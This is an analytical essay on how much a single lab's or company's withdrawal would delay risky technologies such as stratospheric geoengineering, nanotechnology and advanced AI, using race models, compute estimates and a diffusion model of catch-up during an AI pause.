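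Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, had already launched two balloons in Mexico in 2022 that carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide, and his company, Make Sunsets, later sold "cooling credits" for further launches. Stardust, a company founded by Israeli scientists, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop reflective particles and a way of spreading them. The same year Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced nearly £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. David Keith, one of the leaders of SCoPEx, had moved to the University of Chicago in 2023 to build a programme on climate engineering.

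Whether these projects replaced SCoPEx depends on the milestone. If it is the careful measurement of particles released in the stratosphere, the cancellation may have delayed it by several years. Iseman's first balloons carried no instruments to show where the gas went, so they added nothing to the science SCoPEx was meant to do. If the milestone is a company ready to sell geoengineering to governments, the delay is probably close to zero, because Stardust's founders didn't need Harvard's results to start. It is also hard to show that the cancellation caused any of the later projects, since rising temperatures would have drawn people to the subject anyway.

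The two fields differ mainly in how hard they are to enter. Anyone can buy a weather balloon and some sulphur dioxide, and the idea has been public for decades, whereas mirror ribosomes are not available to buy. When a technology is as cheap as Iseman's, there may be thousands of potential actors, so a well-known university's decision to stop does little more than change who goes first.

### Nanotechnology and the choice not to start

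A field with few workers can also grow faster than anyone intended. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build products by placing molecules exactly where they were needed. The US government has since spent tens of billions of dollars on "nanotechnology", but most has gone to new materials, electronics and medicine rather than to Drexler's machines.

Ben Snodin assessed what is left of that idea in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022), written for effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways to do good. Snodin found that little funding was aimed specifically at this kind of advanced nanotechnology, so one new funder could speed it up considerably. Snodin warned that the extra progress might be hard to reverse if it later looked like a mistake.

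In the race model, adding a third team to a field of two brings the discovery forward by 20 months, the same amount that losing one of three teams delays it. But funding a team is harder to undo than waiting, because a funder who waits can still pay for the team next year. Closing a laboratory after funding it doesn't withdraw its published methods or erase what its students learned. If those students start their own teams, the field begins to grow from within.

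This is an argument for caution in a small field when nobody knows whether its technology will be dangerous. The argument is weaker when most of the progress comes from outside the field. Chemists who design proteins and physicists who move single atoms with fine probes have their own reasons to continue, and their methods may bring Drexler's machines closer even if nobody funds the machines directly.

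### Warnings that attract newcomers

Researchers who want to persuade others to stop usually have to explain what they fear, and people then learn that the technology might work. In 1939 Leo Szilard, who was also trying to keep fission results secret, helped Albert Einstein warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt set up a uranium committee that October. It was slow and poorly funded at first, but it grew into the programme that built the first bomb. Some AI companies also began with their founders' concern about AI.

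Warnings can reach people with worse intentions. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had learned of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The warnings interested al-Qaeda in the weapons but did not give it the ability to make them. It then started a small anthrax project, which had produced no weapon by the time American forces invaded Afghanistan in 2001.

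The effect of a public warning depends heavily on that ability, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that, without a warning, each of five capable teams has a 50% chance of going ahead, which makes the chance that at least one does so 97%. A warning cuts each team's chance to 2%, and the chance for the five to 10%, but it also introduces the idea to 10,000 outsiders. If one in 100,000 of them is both willing and able to attempt it, the overall chance that somebody goes ahead is 18%. If the figure is one in 5,000, the overall chance is 88%, only slightly below the 97% without a warning.

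Mirror life is probably near the safer end of this range for now. Zhu's difficulties suggest that an amateur who read the whole 299-page technical report published with the 2024 warning would make no progress. The same publicity would be riskier in 2045 if the ingredients were on sale by then. This is a reason to warn early, while the people who could act on the warning are still few and mostly know one another.

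Warnings also bring money into neighbouring research. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, now offers grants to scientists who study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. The experiments must not involve making mirror bacteria or anything close to them. They may settle whether the danger is real, but they will also train more people to work with mirror molecules.

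## What the absence of one AI developer would change

A few organisations have led artificial intelligence at two very different stages of its development, so its history can help separate the effect of a field's youth from the effect of having few teams. In the early 2010s hardly anyone was openly trying to build *general AI*, a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. By late 2026 companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, but a handful of them still made the best models. If losing one developer would have caused a longer delay in the 2010s than in 2026, the number of leading teams is probably not the reason. The comparison is rough because money, computing power and public interest all grew as the field aged.

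### Founders who were hard to replace

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. At the time, researchers could damage their reputations by talking about general AI, because earlier waves of enthusiasm, including the one for neural networks in the 1960s, had ended in disappointment. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. A group that included Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI the next year, partly because they did not want Google alone to control the technology. Several of OpenAI's senior researchers left and founded Anthropic in 2021.

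In an online discussion in late 2023, one participant argued that nobody else would have done what these founders did. They set out to build general AI, and worried about its dangers, when neither was likely to attract investors. The participant compared their companies to the Manhattan Project because each combined skilled staff, a lot of money and leaders committed to a goal that most people considered remote. If all three had closed in 2023, other companies would have kept enlarging their language models, but general AI might have taken a few decades longer.

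The companies' shared history supports part of this argument, because it suggests that existing developers can lead to new ones. OpenAI was founded partly in response to DeepMind, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so if DeepMind's founders had chosen other work in 2010, the other two companies might never have existed.

In 2025, David Manheim, who studies risks from AI, wrote an alternative history of a world without the three companies. Researchers at Google, Microsoft and several Chinese laboratories still develop language models, but they treat them as dull business software and see no reason to make them much larger. Models trained with as much computing power as GPT-3.5, which ran the first version of ChatGPT in 2022, appear only in 2025. Models as large as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, appear in 2026. By then chips have improved so much that training such a model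 costs several million dollars instead of about a hundred million. Companies then notice that larger models are worth paying for, and by 2028 they have almost caught up with a well-known forecast in which AI overtakes people within a few years.

The delay in this story is about three years at first and then shrinks, as it would in a field whose growth comes mostly from outside it. But Manheim also changed the history of the chip industry by having European regulators push ASML to license its lithography technology to other companies, which makes chips plentiful. It is not obvious that the founders' absence would have caused this, and without the plentiful chips the catch-up would probably have been slower. Manheim says the story is not evidence.

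A reader replied that AI in 2025 would have been only six months to a year behind without Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, whose ideas influenced the founders. Philosophy students already learned about thinking machines, millions of people had followed the chess computer Deep Blue, and the futurists Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec had published predictions of when computers would match people. Manheim answered that people who say this treat technology as predetermined. If Microsoft and Facebook had led the field, they might have had little interest in language models, just as companies neglected solar power for a couple of decades.

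A participant in the 2023 discussion argued for replaceability on different grounds: modern AI became possible only with large clusters of chips, so it arrived about as early as it could have at a cost of roughly $1 billion per model. If so, other founders would have finished at nearly the same time. But somebody still has to decide to spend the money, and the history of one model gives some idea of how long others might have waited.

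### How far behind the others were in 2020

In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors that could do many tasks nobody had specifically trained it to do. Ben Cottier wrote case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He found that DeepMind had produced a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication, though it delayed publishing the results. Researchers at Meta, who set out to copy GPT-3 and share the copy with other researchers, needed 23 months.

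Those figures measure how quickly others followed OpenAI's example. Cottier also considered the case without that example, estimating how much later somebody else would have made the same discovery if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 or its earlier work on *scaling laws*, the regular patterns by which models improve with more computing power and data. Rethink Priorities' summary puts the delay at about six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

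Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, also estimated how early GPT-3 was by combining three figures:

| Method | How early GPT-3 came | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in the computing power used for training | 25 months | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for unusually large models | 2 months | 50% |
| One researcher's impression | 12 months | 20% |

The weighted average is 11 months, but the three figures differ so much that this is little more than an informed guess. Even the largest figure is only about two years.

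DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data to build a model like GPT-3. According to Cottier, they hadn't recognized how useful such a model would be, or how predictably it would improve with size. The final training run cost OpenAI about $12 million, which Google could easily have afforded. This fits the idea that belief in large models was rare. It also suggests that by 2020 the absence of the believers would have delayed the technology by months rather than decades, since large companies could build such models as soon as they were convinced.

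However, the six-month figure assumes that OpenAI had existed until 2020. OpenAI's closest rivals had learned from it, as Hilbert had from Einstein's earlier papers. Nvidia had based an earlier large model, Megatron, on OpenAI's GPT-2. Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he joined it from OpenAI in October 2019. If OpenAI's founders had done something else in 2015, the delay could easily have been longer than six months, perhaps as long as Manheim's three years.

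### The gaps in late 2026

By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many tests into one score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both on tasks from Epoch's own work. Other rankings differed on which model came first. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from eleven specialist fields, such as chip design and finance.

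The lead also changes hands often. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points on Epoch's index and Anthropic's best model 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 GPT-6 Astra and a newer Anthropic model shared the top score of 169, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. GPT-6 Astra's own score had risen three points between the two reports, so Google's three-point gap was no larger than an ordinary revision.

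If any one of these companies had vanished that autumn, the best model on sale would have been about as good as before. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were further behind. Mantell and Stewart report that on cybersecurity tests they matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. These comparisons cover only released models, so a company's actual lead may be larger.

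#### Who has the computing power

Companies need enormous numbers of chips to train such models and run them for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of the five American developers that have the most, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. A faster chip counts as more than one H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

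| Developer, December 2025 | H100 equivalents, central estimate | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

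These five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest ran other kinds of AI, such as systems that choose what people see on social media. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, though they may also rent chips.

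Suppose Anthropic had closed at the end of 2025 and its chips had stood idle. The other four companies would have had 81% of the five's combined computing power. The world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, the four would have needed about two months to make up the missing 19%. All five together would have kept growing too, so the four would have reached every later level of computing power about two months later than the five would have.

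Someone else would almost certainly have used the chips, though. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, and most of them could have found other customers. In 2026 Anthropic itself agreed to rent a whole data centre, with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. If rivals took over a departing company's chips, the field would mainly lose the knowledge of that company's staff and whatever they would have discovered next. Google, however, owns its chips and could leave them unused.

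It would be much harder for a new company to replace a departing developer in 2026 than in 2020. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In 2020, OpenAI had spent about $49 million on computing to develop GPT-3, including failed attempts and early experiments. A newcomer then needed an unusual belief and a moderate amount of money, but the amount needed in 2026 is extraordinary. However, the remaining leaders already have both the belief and the money, and can expand.

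The number of leading developers is therefore similar, but losing one would probably cause less delay now, apparently because its rivals no longer need to be persuaded of the field's central idea. This supports the view that a technology's youth affects the delay separately from how few developers lead it, at least while the central idea is in doubt. The support is only modest, because the early delay is one researcher's estimate and the later one is calculated from computing power.

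### What followers could do without a leader

If the leading AI developer disappeared, a developer six months behind could reach the next milestone more than six months after the leader would have, because it may be keeping up by learning from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this in a study of how two rival countries could check that each was keeping an agreement to pause AI development.

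The follower in the model makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount a each month, and it also closes a share δ of the gap by learning from the leader. Economists call this second part *diffusion*. If the leader stops when the gap is G, the follower's speed is at first a + δG. As the gap closes, the follower has less to learn and slows down. It catches up after:

time to catch up = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

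u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, its lag in months was G / (a + δG). Dividing the first quantity by this lag gives (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

Gan uses a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, which makes this ratio 2 and u about 3.9. Diffusion then provides 80% of the follower's progress. In the full version of the model, where computing power grows and AI speeds up its own development, the share is 81%. These percentages are calculated from an assumed lag and catch-up time, not measured. Gan took both assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the lag were eight months, diffusion would provide only 58%.

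After catching up, the follower has nobody to learn from. In Gan's full model, its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed when both have equally capable AI. The leader would have needed 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the leader stops for good at the start of that period, the follower builds AI that surpasses human scientists about 48 months after the stop, according to the model's equations. The delay is about two and a half years, five times the follower's original lag.

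If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months without any diffusion. Under the same equations, AI that surpasses human scientists would then arrive less than two months late.

OpenAI and Anthropic are much more like the equal followers than the weak one, since they have similar AI models and comparable computing power. Developers with few chips, including many in China, may be closer to the weak follower, and their short lag could be a misleading guide to what they would achieve alone. The model assumes that a leader learns nothing from its rivals, but OpenAI and Anthropic copy each other's ideas even when neither is ahead overall. The model therefore leaves out one way that losing an equal would slow progress.

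### Guesses about one company and about three

In an online discussion in mid-2023, a critic of Anthropic guessed that the company's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months. The critic thought competition from Anthropic had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Those releases attracted money and talent to the whole field, so the critic expected the effect to grow.

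The person on the other side replied that releasing a product some months early does not bring advanced AI forward by the same number of months. OpenAI would have continued its research if it had kept ChatGPT private a little longer, and GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much when it came out. Money and staff that arrived later probably mattered less in those few months than companies that were already at work. They also questioned whether the time gained would grow, because if every later demonstration and investment happens three months sooner, advanced AI comes only three months sooner.

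Both people were guessing how releases would have gone otherwise, which nobody can test. The critic's estimate also concerned a time when, by the critic's own account, OpenAI and Anthropic had almost no competition besides each other. By late 2026 Google was also close behind OpenAI, so Anthropic's absence would have reduced the competitive pressure on OpenAI less.

In a 2025 discussion of whether Anthropic should stop on its own, one participant made a much larger guess. They thought advanced AI would arrive five to ten years later if Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all stopped, because other developers were mostly copying these three or pursuing dead ends. The participant's example was o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024 after training it to reason at length before answering. Many researchers had been experimenting with similar ideas, but companies invested large sums in them only after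 OpenAI showed that they worked.

Losing the three companies' computing power would not by itself cause a delay of five to ten years. They had about 74% of the five developers' total at the end of 2025. If the other two doubled their computing power every seven months, they would reach that total in a little over a year. The rest of the delay would have to come from missing ideas and conviction. In the simple version of Gan's model, where diffusion provides 80% of the followers' progress and nobody's research speeds up, losing the leader just before an 18-month stage delays its completion by about seven years. In the full version, the delay is two and a half years because growing computing power and better AI also help the followers. A delay of five to ten years is therefore possible, but only if the followers depend heavily on the leaders and get little help from outside growth.

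#### Why a third of the companies would not cause a third of the delay

Under the race model, one company's departure would not cause the delay of two or three years that dividing by three suggests. Suppose each of the three companies has a 20% yearly hazard rate of reaching some milestone, and everybody else together has 10%.

| Companies that stop | Expected wait | Extra delay from the latest departure |
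|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | – |
| One | 2 years | 7 months |
| Two | 3.3 years | 16 months |
| All three | 10 years | 80 months |

The total delay is about eight and a half years, within the participant's range. The first departure adds only seven months, much less than a third of the total, which would be nearly three years. Most of the delay comes from the last departure, because until then somebody is still working at the frontier. If the remaining leaders also hire the departed developer's staff and rent its chips, the first departure adds even less.

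The participant who made the estimate seems to have understood this, because they described one company's exit as significant mainly as a step towards getting all three to stop. For the same reason, a funder or government that tries to slow the field by persuading one leading developer at a time may see very little result until it has persuaded nearly all of them.

### Objections to stopping

A common objection is that an overhang would build up. If developers stopped for two years while the world's computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, they would have about eleven times as much when they resumed, and progress could be very fast. Gan's model includes a version of this. If both countries pause but their computing power keeps growing, a follower that secretly resumes at the start of the pause could catch up with the leader in 12 months. If it resumes after two years, it could catch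 up in less than six months, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond.

The objection is much weaker when only one company stops, because its rivals keep using the available chips and no unused stock builds up. Chip production might also grow more slowly in a general pause, because AI developers are among the largest buyers of AI chips. Epoch AI attributes tight supplies and a rise of about 30% in rental prices in 2026 mostly to OpenAI and Anthropic. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year without such customers, computing power would slightly more than double in two years instead of growing elevenfold.

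#### Losing the more careful developers

Companies that worry about the dangers of AI are the most likely to stop because of them. If they stopped, they would leave the field to developers who worry less, and their own research on making AI safe would end. This objection is about whether the delay would be worth having, and it can hold even if the delay is long. In Manheim's alternative history, for example, AI arrives later, but the companies that build it have spent years treating its failures as minor software faults.

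Supporters of stopping reply that a company could stop developing new models and still do safety research. It could spend its remaining money on that research, study existing models, and negotiate access to newer ones from other developers. They also argue that a careful company needs investors, which gives it reasons to oppose rules that would slow every developer. An opponent in the 2023 discussion thought this far from obvious, since large companies in other industries have often supported rules that slow their business. The argument about safety research is stronger for the first few years, because a company that no longer sells new models will eventually run out of money.

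#### Staff who move to rivals

When a company closes, its staff can take their skills elsewhere. Anthropic's founders, for example, included people who had developed GPT-3, and one observer guessed that they had privately matched it within about six months of starting the company. A small team may be enough to repeat work that others have already done. According to Rethink Priorities, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them could probably have reproduced GPT-3 in 2022 on a computing budget of about $10 million.

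The participant who considered the founders irreplaceable expected less from departing staff, because many excellent researchers cannot lead a company or raise billions of dollars, and those who could would split into several smaller companies competing for the same investors. This argument is reasonable for closures in 2023, which the participant expected to reduce investors' interest. In 2026, the staff would not have to start companies, because rivals with plenty of money and chips would be eager to hire them.

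How many of the staff would accept similar jobs elsewhere probably depends on why the company closed. Most would look for such work if the company ran out of money, but many would not if they had concluded that the work was too dangerous, and their departure would reduce the field's capacity. Another participant in the 2025 discussion argued that a few individuals matter more than the companies do. If Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model, had decided not to pursue it, the participant doubted that somebody else would have had the idea a month later. On that view, a company's closure could have little effect if its best researchers carried on elsewhere, while a handful of resignations could matter a great deal.

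#### The political effect of a shutdown

The largest effect of one company's departure might be on everybody else's decisions. People who favour a shutdown argue that governments would find it hard to ignore the warning if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it thought its own product was too dangerous. Several AI companies have said they might prefer to slow down but cannot while their competitors continue, and if one stopped anyway, it would show that agreement was possible.

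In a 2026 discussion, one sceptic predicted that most people would dismiss a developer's warning as an unprofitable business making excuses, unless the company was OpenAI or Anthropic. Others fear that governments would believe the warning and respond by building the technology themselves, as the United States eventually did after Szilard and Einstein wrote to Roosevelt.

Even an unlikely political response could outweigh the direct delay. Suppose one company's exit directly delays advanced AI by two months and has a 5% chance of leading to a general halt of five years. The possibility of a halt adds three months to the expected delay, more than the exit itself. If there is also a 5% chance that the exit provokes a government programme that brings advanced AI forward by two years, the expected delay falls by a little over a month. If the chance of such a programme is 20% instead, the expected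 delay is almost zero. Nobody has measured any of these chances, and no leading AI company has yet shut down over the dangers of its own work.
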